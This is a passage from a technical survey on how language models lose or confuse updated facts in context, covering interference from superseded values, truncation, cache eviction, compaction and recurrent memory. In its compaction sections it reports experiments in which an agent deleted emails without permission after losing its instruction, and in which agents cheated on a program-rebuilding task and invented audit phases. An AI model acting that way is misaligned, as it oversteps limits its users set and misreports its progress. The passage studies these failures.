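If the question is about the current pressure, the answer is 120, and the most likely wrong answers are 150 and 135, which have the same label. But 150 is correct if the question is about the first pressure, so the model needs to keep it available without giving it as the current value.

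The causal mask makes a question about the first value easier to answer than one about the latest. The vectors at "pressure 150" can record that the label "pressure" is new, because that depends only on earlier text. Whether an entry is the latest depends on the text after it, which its vectors can't reflect, so the model has to determine this from later positions.

*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this choice in a one-layer transformer where the probability of giving a value equals the attention weight on it. The formula for dilution by filler applies again, but the competitors are now k superseded values, each of which is a plausible answer. If the last value's score is 3 higher than each of theirs, its share of the weight is as follows.

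| Values given for the label | Superseded values (k) | Share of the last value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 49 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.17 |
| 300 | 299 | 0.06 |

The share follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of k. In the curve's fairly straight middle, each doubling of the number of superseded values lowers the share by about 17 percentage points.

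### Forty-six labels with up to 400 values each

Chupei Wang and Jiaqiu Vince Sun measured this decline in *Unable to Forget*. Their streams had 46 labels, such as "visual art" and "tools", and each label received between 3 and 400 values. The value of "visual art" might change from Braque to Pollock to Basquiat. Updates came in random order, but never twice in a row for the same label. In the prompt, the researchers named the labels before and after the stream and asked only for the last value of each.

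The models ranged from 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters. Their accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so going from 3 values to 6 lowered it about as much as going from 200 to 400. The largest models were still fairly accurate at 400. Those in the next size group started at 100%, and all but one ended at 0%.

Most wrong answers were earlier values of the right label. With few updates, they were values from just before the last one. With more updates, they came from further back, and at the highest loads the models often gave one of the label's first values or a word that was not in the stream.

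More updates also make the text longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version with a fixed length. All 46 labels received 125 or 350 values, and only the number of labels in the question varied. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly 100% accurate with two labels to track and less than 5% accurate with all 46. The text length and the number of superseded values per label stayed the same, so the drop comes from having more labels to track and more answers to write.

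Guo and colleagues gave one variable 64 old values and then a current one in a text of 320 lines. They used a cleaner control, a text of the same length with no overwritten values. GPT-4o and two open models with at least 70 billion parameters made some mistakes on the first text but none on the control, so the overwritten values must have caused the mistakes.

The order of updates also affects accuracy. When Wang and Sun put all the updates to one label together before moving on to the next, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a certain number of updates and then suddenly dropped almost to zero. In larger models, the drop came after more updates. Before the drop, the grouping may help because the first entry under a new label comes right after the last value of the old one, so an attention head that attends to the previous entry could mark that value as final. This doesn't explain why accuracy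 then drops so suddenly.

Longer values also reduced accuracy. With 20 updates per label, no model reached 40% when each value was ten words run together, and most were close to zero at forty words. Wang and Sun conclude that labels, updates and value length all draw on one limited resource, much like human working memory. The effect of length could also be explained more simply, because each added word is another chance for error. A model that gets each word right 91% of the time, independently of the others, will get all ten right 39% of the time and all forty right only 2% of the time.

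### Asking for the first value or the last

Chattaraj and Raj gave 39 models similar streams and asked for either the first or the last value of each label. Average accuracy on first values was 96% with 50 values per label, 73% with 100 and 25% with 300. Average accuracy on last values fell from 94% with three values per label to 3% with 300.

Each model's score is the area under its accuracy curve, with a maximum of about 188. All 39 models scored higher on first values than on last values. OpenAI's o1 had the widest gap, scoring 186.4 for first values and 22.0 for last values. Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly balanced, at 178.4 and 170.3, so a strong preference for first values is not inevitable.

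The design of the test may have contributed to the gap. The stream opened with one entry for each of the 46 labels, so a model could find all the first values together, while the last values were scattered among other updates. First values also have an advantage from the causal mask, and both advantages can arise without a general bias towards early text.

The scores of individual models should be treated with some caution. Five models have the same first-value score, 162.5. GPT-5's score equals o1's even though its accuracy with 300 values is listed as 38% and o1's as 100%. At that level the stream contains 13,800 entries, too many to fit into the study's smallest window of 8,000 tokens, so some failures may be due to missing text. Results also varied between random streams. With 200 or more values per label, last-value accuracy was above 85% on some streams and below 5% on others.

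### Model size, invented values and the comparison with people

The two papers reach different conclusions about whether larger models are better at finding the last value. In a regression on open models, Wang and Sun found that larger models did better, while the advertised window size made no significant difference. Chattaraj and Raj found that model size explained 49% of the variation in first-value scores but only 6% in last-value scores, and the latter could be due to chance. They suggest a possible reason for the difference, which is that their sample had more mixture-of-experts models. These models use only some of their parameters for each token, so their total parameter count overstates their effective size.

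A bigger problem is that Chattaraj and Raj had to estimate the sizes of closed models. They list GPT-5 nano at 2.5 trillion parameters, the same as GPT-5. Among Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models, whose sizes are public, the last-value score rises from 1.0 at 1 billion parameters to 16.8 at 3 billion, 57.1 at 8 billion and 87.1 at 70 billion, then falls to 57.2 at 405 billion. Size probably does help, but only up to a point.

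They also disagree about how often models invent values. Wang and Sun report that invented values became more common at high loads, but Chattaraj and Raj found that they made up only 0.2% of last-value errors. Another 56% were other values of the right label, and in 43% of cases the model gave no value.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers counted errors. Chattaraj and Raj pooled errors from all loads, which hides any rise at the highest loads. They also excluded sessions in which they could extract answers for fewer than half the labels, and these may have been the sessions in which models failed most completely. There is little to dispute at low loads. Guo and colleagues collected 333 mistakes from Qwen2.5 7B, using prompts with at most eight old values, and found that 331 were old values of the right variable and none were invented.

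Chattaraj and Raj call their result the reverse of the human pattern, in which new learning usually disturbs old memories more than old learning disturbs new ones. But they didn't test people, and they note that the human pattern depends on the experiment and can reverse after extended earlier learning. When the last value follows 299 others, a great deal of earlier learning can interfere with it.

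Wang and Sun draw a different contrast, writing that people's recall of the latest value levels off as earlier values accumulate because people can detach outdated values from their labels. They base this on earlier psychology experiments. Human working memory holds only about four chunks, so nobody could report the last values of 46 labels without taking notes, and those experiments must have used much easier tasks. A fair comparison would give people and models the same short streams.

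### What the model still holds when it gives an old value

A model can answer with an old value while still holding the current one, much as models in the n-back tests held information that they failed to use. Guo and colleagues tested this in 1,200 conversations in which a user changes preferences about meals, music or ways of learning. They trained a probe to read the current preference from the model's final layer at the point where it answers. When the model gave an old value, the probe still assigned the current one an average probability of 85% for Qwen2.5 7B and 82% for Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained on shuffled answers assigned it only 3% to 6%.

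In Qwen, the share of attention given to old values was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model was wrong than when it was right. In Llama, the difference was only 1.2 points and may be due to chance, so the evidence for misplaced attention is much stronger in Qwen.

To test whether attention causes the errors, Guo and colleagues took 120 prompts that Qwen got wrong and made copies in which the earlier values belonged to other variables. Qwen answered the copies correctly. The researchers then replaced the attention keys of the old values in the failed runs with those from the successful runs. Qwen's preference for the current value over the old one had been weaker in the failed runs, and the replacement closed 49% of that gap. Replacing the current value's keys instead weakened the preference further. The errors thus came from how well the old values' keys matched the question, while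 the current value's entry was intact.

A model can also become more likely to give an old value when someone mentions it again. In one test, the user repeated an old preference and said that it no longer applied. Qwen gave old values 14.8% of the time when this remark came 20–32 messages before the question, and 36.7% of the time when it came 2–8 messages before. GPT-4o never gave an old value in either version.

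### Why the recency effect doesn't settle the choice

The latest value of a fact tends to be near the end of the window, where the recency effect should make it easier to use. But the experiments that show this effect usually test retrieval of a fact that appears only once, so a rough preference for late text is enough. When a fact is updated repeatedly, the second-to-last value is also near the end, and the model has to tell it apart from the last one.

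When a model mistakenly answers with an old value, it often gives a recent one. Guo and colleagues found that, with four old values to choose from, Qwen2.5 7B gave the most recent in 81% of its old-value errors, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. With two old values, it gave the more recent one in all 54 errors. At the same load, however, Chattaraj and Raj found that most wrong answers came from near the start of the stream. They asked about 46 labels instead of one variable, which may matter, but no experiment has tested this.

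A distance penalty like ALiBi's would favour the last value, though not decisively. In a stream of 46 labels, the same label returns about every 46 entries, or 230 tokens if an entry takes five. With a slope of 1/256, the previous value gets 0.41 times the weight of the last one, and the value before that gets 0.17 times. However many old values there are, their weights add up to at most 0.69 times the last value's weight, so the last value keeps at least 59% of the total. If models relied on such a penalty, accuracy would level off as updates accumulated. In *Unable to Forget* accuracy continues to decline, which suggests that models don't rely on one.

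Rotary codes give even less protection. Guo and colleagues describe a head with a single pair of numbers that makes a full turn every ten tokens. If the current value is one token back and an old value is five tokens back, the current value gets about six times as much attention as the old one. If both move five tokens further back, the old value gets about six times as much attention as the current one, although their order is unchanged. A real head combines many pairs and need not reverse in this way.

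At very high loads, the models tested by Wang and Sun tended to return the earliest values instead. The primacy effect may contribute, since early tokens have more routes to the output and often receive a lot of attention. Position and label both influence which value a model returns, but neither reliably identifies the latest statement.

### Gathering statements instead of tracking changes

Someone reading a story about objects in boxes might picture what is in each box and update that picture with each sentence. A transformer could in principle do something similar, because the vectors at each new sentence can draw on everything before it. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of updating in open models. Their texts list the contents of seven boxes, then describe objects being put in, removed or moved, and end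 with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

In CodeLlama 13B, probes trained on the vector at the final word correctly identified the box each mentioned object was in less than 30% of the time. Probes that only had to say whether an object was in the box named in the question were right almost 90% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The vector therefore encoded the contents of the relevant box but apparently not those of the others. The model also didn't seem to process the changes one after another in successive layers, because the box's earlier contents didn't show up in earlier layers.

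Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the relevant statements all at once, when the question reveals which box matters. Simple probes can miss information that a model stores in a complicated form, so the models may still keep some kind of running record of the boxes. Other researchers have trained small transformers that follow changes step by step, so the design doesn't rule out this kind of tracking.

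After "Remove the jar from Box 2", the models rely on a surprisingly crude signal, which Tang and colleagues call a remove tag. The vector at "jar" in that sentence carries the tag, which makes the jar a less likely answer. Erasing the tag put the jar back in the answer. The vector at the box number carries more precise information, linking the removal to Box 2, but erasing that information didn't change the answer.

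The tag therefore suppresses the object in every box. The standard test doesn't reveal this flaw, because each object appears in only one box. Tang and colleagues predicted three situations in which this flaw should cause errors and tested each one. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object.

| Situation | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove it from Box 0, where there is no hat | 84% | 49% |
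| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach from Box 1 and later puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

In the first two situations, erasing the tag in a single layer brought the object back in 59% to 74% of the failures. With the peach, this worked in only 24% of CodeLlama's failures, perhaps because the model also has to determine which statement came later. Llama 3.1 70B rarely failed this test, so it must have some way of using the order of the statements.

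Gathering statements is harder when an update describes a change instead of giving a new value. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WMIP*, tested 18 models on problems like this one: Leo has 15 points, gets 2 from Carol, loses 2, then loses 3. How many does he have? A model can't answer by choosing the latest statement, because the answer, 12, isn't in the text.

On average, the models were right 90% of the time when updates assigned a new colour, place or status, and 85% of the time on a single step of arithmetic. After three to seven changes to people's points, the models gave the right total 32% of the time. With 50 or more changes, no model exceeded 10%.

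The 16-token limit on answers explains part of the failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero because all its answers ran past the limit. When Hou and colleagues allowed 512 tokens and asked the models to write out their steps, average accuracy rose to 88%, and Sonnet got all 60 problems right. Writing the running total after each change puts the current value into the text, so the model no longer has to combine all the changes at once.

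### Current frontier models

In 2025, Wang and Sun found that reasoning models were generally no better than ordinary models at finding the last value of an updated fact. Newer reasoning models have largely solved the simple form of this task. In each of 36 scenarios, Guo and colleagues gave one record 256 old identifiers followed by a current one. GPT-4o found the current identifier in only 4 scenarios, even when it could write a sentence of reasoning first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found it in all 36, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 34.

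GPT-5's perfect score may differ from its middling last-value score of 99.2 in the study by Chattaraj and Raj because that study asked for 46 last values at once. The fixed-length experiment with Llama 4 Maverick suggests that asking for many values at once makes the task much harder.

Models still make mistakes when they have to follow long chains of dependent changes. Guo and colleagues wrote logs in which parcels move among 16 slots through 2,048 operations, and asked which parcel was in a given slot at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, and another nine of its answers were cut off by the output limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the prompt stated the final contents of the slots. Interference between old and new values is only part of the difficulty, because the last log entry for a slot may show only that its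 contents came from another slot, and the model then has to trace the parcel back through earlier operations.

Models did much better on decisions that depended on fewer changing requirements. With the full history in the window, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the best option in 88 to 95 of 96 booking and scheduling problems. These problems and the parcel logs are artificial, so we can't infer from them how often AI agents make such mistakes in ordinary work.

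### Instructions to forget and other remedies

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore the old values. Wang and Sun inserted instructions late in the stream to forget all previous updates to a label. At 100 updates per label, this changed accuracy by less than 10 points, and it made GPT-4.1 mini less accurate. In many of the remaining errors, the model answered with a value from just before the instruction. Qian et al. (2026), in *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?*, also found that models with stronger memory were not correspondingly better at disregarding what they should forget.

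The causal mask prevents such an instruction from changing earlier entries, so the model has to apply it later, when it chooses an answer. Asking the models to work out where the answer would be didn't help either. They correctly replied that it was at the end of the stream but still gave the wrong value about as often as before.

Wang and Sun got better results by interrupting the stream with a question about the current values and a made-up reply from the assistant, then presenting the remaining updates as a new task. With 150 updates per label, this made Gemini 2.0 Flash about as accurate as it normally was with 30 to 45. Accuracy still declined as updates accumulated, and the method doesn't help someone who needs the older values later.

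Guo and colleagues tried changing the attention scores. A separate program identified the current and old values in the conversation, then raised the current value's scores and lowered the old values' scores in selected heads. For comparison, they left attention alone and added a reminder of the current value just before the question. The table gives the accuracy of the five models for which they tailored the size of the change to each conversation.

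| Model | No help | Adjusted attention | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.5% | 95.2% | 99.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.7% | 93.1% | 68.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.7% | 88.6% | 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 5.4% | 81.4% | 98.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.1% | 91.9% | 82.8% |

The adjustment shows that attention can control which value the model gives, but the program must be given the right answer first, which limits its practical use. Applying the same adjustment to every conversation raised Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy only from 40.5% to 41.7%.

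Xie (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, trains a small network to detect when a new cache entry seems to replace an older one. The network gives the older entry a score near zero, which keeps it in the cache but sharply reduces its attention weight. In a tiny transformer with 793,000 parameters, this gave 97% accuracy with ten superseded values, while every alternative, including the same model with an ordinary cache, stayed below 18%. Large models already handle ten updates well, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would help them with hundreds.

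When an AI agent looks up stored notes, the old and new versions of a fact may both be in the window. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) compares prompts of equal size in which the update appears beside either an unrelated statement or the obsolete one. Two Qwen models were less accurate with the obsolete statement, and whenever it changed a right answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer was the old value. The old values in this test often matched common knowledge while the updates contradicted it, which probably made the models more likely to give the old values. The paper recommends that memory systems retire obsolete facts, give them less weight or mark them as inactive.

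Marking an old value as out of date may work better than a general instruction to forget, because the mark can stand right beside the value. In conversations from Guo and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B gave the user's current preference only 12% of the time when the user mentioned an old one again shortly before the question. When the user said in that remark that the old preference was out of date, accuracy rose to 63%, about the same as when neutral text replaced the remark. But Qwen still gave an old value in 26% of the marked conversations, compared with 17% of those with neutral text.

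## How text leaves the window: truncation, eviction and summarising

Old values cause errors because they stay in the window, but in a long enough conversation, some text must leave before more can come in. This displacement is the only way a standard transformer completely loses text it has read. Distance and interference can make earlier text hard to use, but its keys and values stay in the cache until something removes them.

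Software outside the model usually determines which text leaves the context window, because a transformer has no operation for discarding text. One program assembles each request and another manages the cache, and either can leave text out. The model takes part only when the software prompts it to write a summary.

Suppose a nurse talks to a chatbot throughout a shift. In the first message, at eight in the morning, the nurse reports a reading of 150 and tells the chatbot never to suggest a dose without asking first. The window holds 10,000 tokens. By evening, the conversation has reached 12,000 tokens and the latest reading is 120. The nurse then asks for the morning reading.

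| Method | The 150 and the rule, at the start | The 120, near the end |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the request | Still in the saved conversation, but the model gives no answer | The same |
| Drop the oldest turns | Gone | Intact |
| Limit attention to recent tokens | Only what later tokens have copied | Intact |
| Delete low-scoring cache entries | Depends on their scores | Usually intact |
| Replace the history with a summary | Only what the summary includes | In the summary, or intact if the program keeps recent turns |
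| Summarise, but keep the history searchable | Outside the window until the model looks them up | As in the row above |

### Dropping the oldest turns

The simplest method is truncation. According to OpenAI's developer reference, as quoted in the forum thread *Conversations API*, a request that exceeds the window fails by default. If the developer turns on automatic truncation, the service drops items from the beginning of the conversation until the rest fits. Another thread, *Documentation issues*, quotes a version of the reference in which the service drops items from the middle. The nurse's rule would be lost under the first version but might survive under the second, even with the same model.

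Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* mentions that chat interfaces can use a rolling window, in which the oldest text leaves first. Such a window suits small talk better than work, because people tend to give their instructions at the start.

A product's window can also be much smaller than its model's. Google advertises up to a million tokens for the paid Gemini plans. *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to* (Simons, June 2026) reports complaints that Gemini chats lost earlier instructions and code well before reaching that limit. One user believed the service could accept a huge file with the first message but then kept only about 16,000 tokens of conversation active, or 25 to 30 messages. Others said AI Studio, another Google platform, gave them the full window.

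The figure of 16,000 is a user's estimate, and interference can look much like truncation to a user. But if the same model remembers more in AI Studio, the software around it must account for the difference. A developer makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's service in *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, reporting that automatic truncation cut anything over about 75,000 tokens to around 72,000, although the models could take far more.

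### Attention limited to recent tokens

Sliding-window attention makes displacement part of the model itself. Each token in such a layer attends only to the most recent w tokens, including itself, so the program can delete older keys and values from that layer's cache.

Information can still travel further by moving through several layers. With a window of three, the fifth token attends to the third, fourth and fifth. In the layer below, the third token attended to the first, so some of the first token's content can reach the fifth in two steps. One layer reaches w − 1 tokens back, and L layers reach

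L × (w − 1)

For a window of 1,024 tokens and 32 layers, that is 32 × 1,023, or 32,736 tokens.

This is an upper limit, and little information may arrive from that far back. If attention is even and we ignore the residual stream, the first token in the small example supplies one ninth of the content at the fifth token. With a window of 1,024, the farthest token within reach of two layers would supply about a millionth. The causal mask makes this harder, because the tokens in between must pick up the 150 before the nurse asks for it.

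Designers therefore often mix these layers with full-attention layers. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples. Gemma 4 31B alternates between 1,024-token windows and full attention, and Step 3.7 Flash has three layers with 512-token windows for every full-attention layer. If all layers store entries of the same size, Step's cache for 100,000 tokens is about a quarter of what full attention would need. The full-attention layers keep the 150 in their cache, so the model can still attend to it directly.

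### Deleting entries from the cache

Eviction removes individual entries from the key-value cache to save memory, sometimes long before the window is full. StreamingLLM, an early method, keeps the most recent tokens and the first few, which many attention heads use as attention sinks, and deletes everything in between. H2O keeps the tokens that have received the most attention so far. SnapKV keeps those that receive attention from the last part of the prompt, which often contains the question.

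*Error Certificates for KV-Cache Eviction via Randomized Design* (2026) compares such methods in about 74,000 generations by four models with up to 8 billion parameters. A failure is a question that a model answers correctly with the full cache but wrongly with the reduced one. On artificial retrieval tests from 6,000 to 125,000 tokens, StreamingLLM-style eviction was "catastrophic" at every length, while eviction that took the question into account did almost no harm. However, such a method needs the question in advance, and at four in the afternoon nothing in the conversation shows that the nurse will ask about the 150.

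Accuracy depends heavily on how much of the cache is deleted. *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) tests seven methods on the 13 RULER tasks. With 10% of the cache removed, the best methods matched the full cache's average score of about 93, but with 75% removed, SnapKV averaged 39.8. The model could still identify the most frequent words in a text as well as it did with the full cache, presumably because losing most copies of a common word does little harm. But on the hardest search for a single hidden item, accuracy fell from 99.8% with the full cache to 2.6% with SnapKV.

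Severe eviction can also damage the prompt's structure. In *Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need* (2026), the best unprotected method scored 0.038 on short prompts, compared with 0.315 for the full cache. The method had deleted the attention sinks and the tokens that mark where the instructions and the question begin. Protecting these few tokens mattered more than how the method chose which others to keep.

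A model's output can stay fluent after eviction even when the model has stopped following some of its instructions. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) finds that some instructions in a prompt lose their effect sooner than others, partly because the eviction method deletes more of their entries. For example, the model might stop following the nurse's rule about doses but still follow a request for short answers. Eviction doesn't always remove every trace of the rule, because later tokens that attended to it while it was in the cache may hold some of its information in their own keys and values.

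### Replacing the history with a summary

Anthropic's *Context windows* names compaction as the primary strategy for long conversations and agent tasks. In the usual procedure, described in *Slipstream* (2026), the agent pauses while a model summarises the history, then continues with the summary in place of the history. Most agent programs compact the history when the window is 90% to 95% full, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026).

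Programs differ in what they keep besides the summary. In *RECAP* (2026), the model writes a handoff note covering progress, constraints and next steps. The new context contains that note, the original task prompt, and the last action with its result. Salle and colleagues used a program that kept only the summary and the system prompt, which holds the application's standing instructions. Anything in the user's first message that the summary doesn't repeat is then lost. A developer can't always check what the summary left out, because the compaction item that OpenAI's API returns isn't meant for people to read.

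Summarising unavoidably loses some information because, as *KVMem* (2026) points out, two different histories can produce the same summary. If the summary is "pressure fell steadily to 120", the morning reading could have been 150 or 165, and the model can't work out which from the summary.

Summaries lose specific details first. *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) reports 378 errors on 1,540 questions that a system answered from summaries of conversations. In 41% of these errors, the retrieved summaries lacked the answer, and in another 29% they had only a vaguer version, such as "her home country" for Sweden. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) reports that after three rounds of compaction, summaries preserved 62% of general knowledge, but only 36% of corrections to how the model should do things and 32% of facts about particular events.

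Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, had Claude compress 2,000 drug measurements into about 3,000 characters. Claude then answered 8 of 20 questions correctly and said it didn't have the information for the other 12. This 40% isn't necessarily typical. In a later test in the same paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 25% of questions correctly after the text had shrunk by half, and none after greater compression.

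### Instructions that vanish

A missing instruction often goes unnoticed, whereas a missing measurement may be noticed when somebody asks for it. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion and instructed it, "don't act until I tell you to". After 100,000 tokens, the program summarised the history and told the agent to continue.

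The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them. Only 25 of the summaries had kept the instruction not to delete without permission. The agent broke that instruction in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the other 75. Restating it after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some summaries had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out, and restating the instruction did not correct that error.

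In a larger test, the experimenters added one instruction at the start of a history of about 100,000 tokens. Only 17% of the instructions survived, averaged over several methods and kinds of conversation. Keeping only the last five turns preserved almost none. Methods that used language models did better, but GPT-5.4 mini's results ranged from 6.7% to 98%. Many of the histories were separate conversations joined together, which probably makes an early instruction look less relevant than it would in one continuous task.

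Real coding sessions gave a milder result. Salle and colleagues took 269 user instructions from 44 sessions and found 81% of them in the next summary. The summaries omitted 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. A likely reason is that a summariser mainly keeps what the agent needs to continue, and the agent can continue without a list of what it mustn't do.

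### What happens over many summaries

Three experiments tracked whether instructions survived repeated compaction. Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, took 20 real instruction files for agents and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 halve the length of each file five times, using the compaction prompt from Anthropic's coding agent. Zahn and Chana scattered 20 project decisions through an 88-turn conversation. Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild a program from its executable and documentation, and checked whether each summary kept three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet.

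| Experiment | Kept after one summary | Kept later |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules in instruction files | 53% | 10% after five |
| Project decisions in a conversation | 91% | 62% after two, 46% after three |
| Rules against cheating | 69% | 36% after ten, 12% after thirty |

The first result is less severe than it sounds, because five halvings leave only 3% of the text. Zerhoudi and colleagues also cut off any output that ran over the limit, which may have removed some rules the model had kept. Still, the model did no better than simple truncation, even though the prompt told it to keep every safety rule. On a larger set of 50 files, keeping the first half of each file preserved 50% of the rules, and keeping the last half preserved 58%.

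The third result combines models that behave very differently. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6's. The models also compacted at different rates, so the later figures may come mostly from models that drop more rules.

*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors will grow faster than the number of summaries, because a mistake in one summary influences the next. The counts of surviving rules don't show this. In the instruction files, the first round of summarising kept 53% of the rules, and the next four each kept an average of about 66% of the remaining rules. But these counts measure omissions, and the prediction also covers false statements that the summaries pass on.

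*Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) describes one such mistake. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had to audit 64 files in 16 phases. Over 138 compactions it skipped two phases, began numbering phases that didn't exist, and eventually reached "Phase 52: Files 203–206". The invented scheme carried over from each summary to the next. This was a single run, but *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) explains how it can happen. Most of the 29 compaction prompts it surveys ask for decisions and next steps, and after compaction an agent can't distinguish a plan it wrote from a fact it established.

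### Why task scores often hold up

Despite these losses, frequent compaction has little effect on scores in many benchmarks. Belcak and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on six sets of long tasks, including coding, research and customer service. Triggering compaction at between 6,000 and 36,000 tokens changed scores by between −3.7 and +5.6 percentage points compared with keeping the full history. Even when the program started a new context after every action, Opus solved 70.2% of the problems in a standard coding test, compared with 70.0% normally, and Sol solved 82.4% instead of 84.4%.

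Salle and colleagues found no measurable effect on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 when they moved the compaction point between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. But GPT-5.3-Codex's score on a test of replicating machine-learning papers fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 at the earliest compaction point.

The two sets of findings are compatible. In these tests the goal stays fixed and the agent saves its work in files, so it can reread most of what a summary leaves out. Belcak and colleagues also put the original task at the start of every new context, so their agents could not lose it. A score for working code doesn't reveal whether the agent forgot a rule along the way. (In the program-rebuilding test, the cheating began before the first compaction, so forgotten rules can't explain why it started.)

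### Notes and a searchable history

OpenAI introduced another method in Codex, its coding agent, together with GPT-6 Astra. The company's reason is that a summary can lose useful details, such as what went wrong with an earlier repair. Astra keeps notes that carry over from one context window to the next, instead of repeatedly compressing everything into a single summary. Earlier windows remain searchable, so the model can look up a requirement or a test result that it never put in its notes.

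According to a user's post, *Experimental Context Management / Compaction in Codex*, Codex also keeps the active context within a token budget and can open a fresh window with a "new_context" command. The feature launched as an experimental option, and OpenAI planned to make it Astra's default within weeks. The announcement doesn't compare scores with and without the feature.

Adding to notes or keeping a searchable history should preserve more than repeatedly rewriting a summary. *ConCise* (2026) points out that when a program rewrites its summary in every round, a fact from the first round has to survive every later rewrite. If the program only adds notes, each note is compressed once, although the notes take up more and more room. A searchable history also prevents losses that no summary could avoid. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent that records coin tosses. A summary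 of fixed size must eventually lose some of the results, but the agent can look up any toss in a saved record.

Searching helps only if the model detects that something is missing. In its analysis of failures, *From Lossy to Verified* counts 106 decisions to answer from summaries alone, and the summaries contained the answer in only 10 of those cases. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file and told the agent where it was. This didn't improve scores on any benchmark, and it lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score on replicating papers from 0.38 to about 0.24.

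It is safer to put rules back automatically. *Delivery, Not Storage* planted ten facts in the file audit. Without any help, 106 of 108 summaries contained none of them. The other two contained all ten, after the agent had happened to find the facts during a search. In a second run, a program reinserted the facts after every compaction, and the final report included all ten even though the last summary had none. Similarly, when Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a small model copy users' instructions into a separate list, over 90% of the instructions survived.

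### Displacement, rehearsal and chunking in people

Dropping the oldest turns roughly resembles displacement from a full human working memory. However, people can protect an old item by rehearsing it, and they may also have a copy in long-term memory. Truncation removes text based only on its position, and the model then has no copy unless the software saved one.

Carrying a fact from one summary to the next is a little like rehearsal. In the first run of the file audit, the planted facts lasted for two summaries after the agent came across them, then disappeared. But someone rehearsing a phone number repeats the same digits, while each summary is a new text based on the last one, so its wording can change. False statements also carry over as easily as true ones.

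A summary also resembles a chunk because it fits more into a limited space, but it can lose details that a chunk preserves. A person who remembers "FBI" can recall the three letters exactly because the chunk was already in long-term memory, and a model can do the same because it learned "FBI" in training. However, a model can't use its weights to recover the readings 150, 135 and 120 from "pressure fell steadily to 120", so it needs the original chart.

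## Models with a fixed-size memory, where new content overwrites old

A standard transformer keeps its text in full until something removes it from the cache, whereas a recurrent language model starts losing earlier text as soon as it processes more. Instead of a growing cache, each layer of a recurrent model has a fixed-size memory called the recurrent state, which the model updates at every token. The updated state is the layer's only record of earlier text, so "decay" and "overwriting" can describe literally what happens to it.

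Developers accept the loss because a fixed state saves memory and computation. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, each head of a recurrent layer in Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, has a state of 128 by 128 numbers. A cache with keys and values of length 128 adds 256 numbers per token, so it outgrows that state after 64 tokens. The state stays the same size even after a million tokens, and each new token takes the same amount of computation.

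### Adding, fading and correcting

The simplest recurrent layer is attention without the softmax, which researchers call linear attention. Its output for a query q is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by the dot product of its key with q. Since no score depends on the others, the layer can combine keys and values before it sees the query. At each token it updates the state S by

S ← S + vkᵀ

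where vkᵀ is the table made by multiplying every entry of the value v by every entry of the key k. To answer a query, it computes Sq. The result is exactly the same as from a full cache read without softmax. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, conclude that even an endlessly growing cache would be no more powerful than a fixed state if softmax did not pick sharply among the stored items.

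This additive rule never removes anything, so the state fills up with old content. A forgetting gate shrinks the state before each addition:

S ← λS + vkᵀ

with λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.99, half of an item is left after 69 tokens and almost nothing after 1,000. At 0.999, 37% is left after 1,000. In a model called RetNet, λ is fixed, so the loss depends only on how many tokens have gone by. That is decay in the strict sense. Mamba-2 computes a new λ from each token, so the loss depends on what the later text contains as well as on how much of it there is. The recurrent layers in Kimi K3 go further and have a separate rate for each row of the state.

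The delta rule corrects the state instead of just adding to it. It looks up what the state currently returns for the new key, which is Sk, and writes only the difference:

S ← S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

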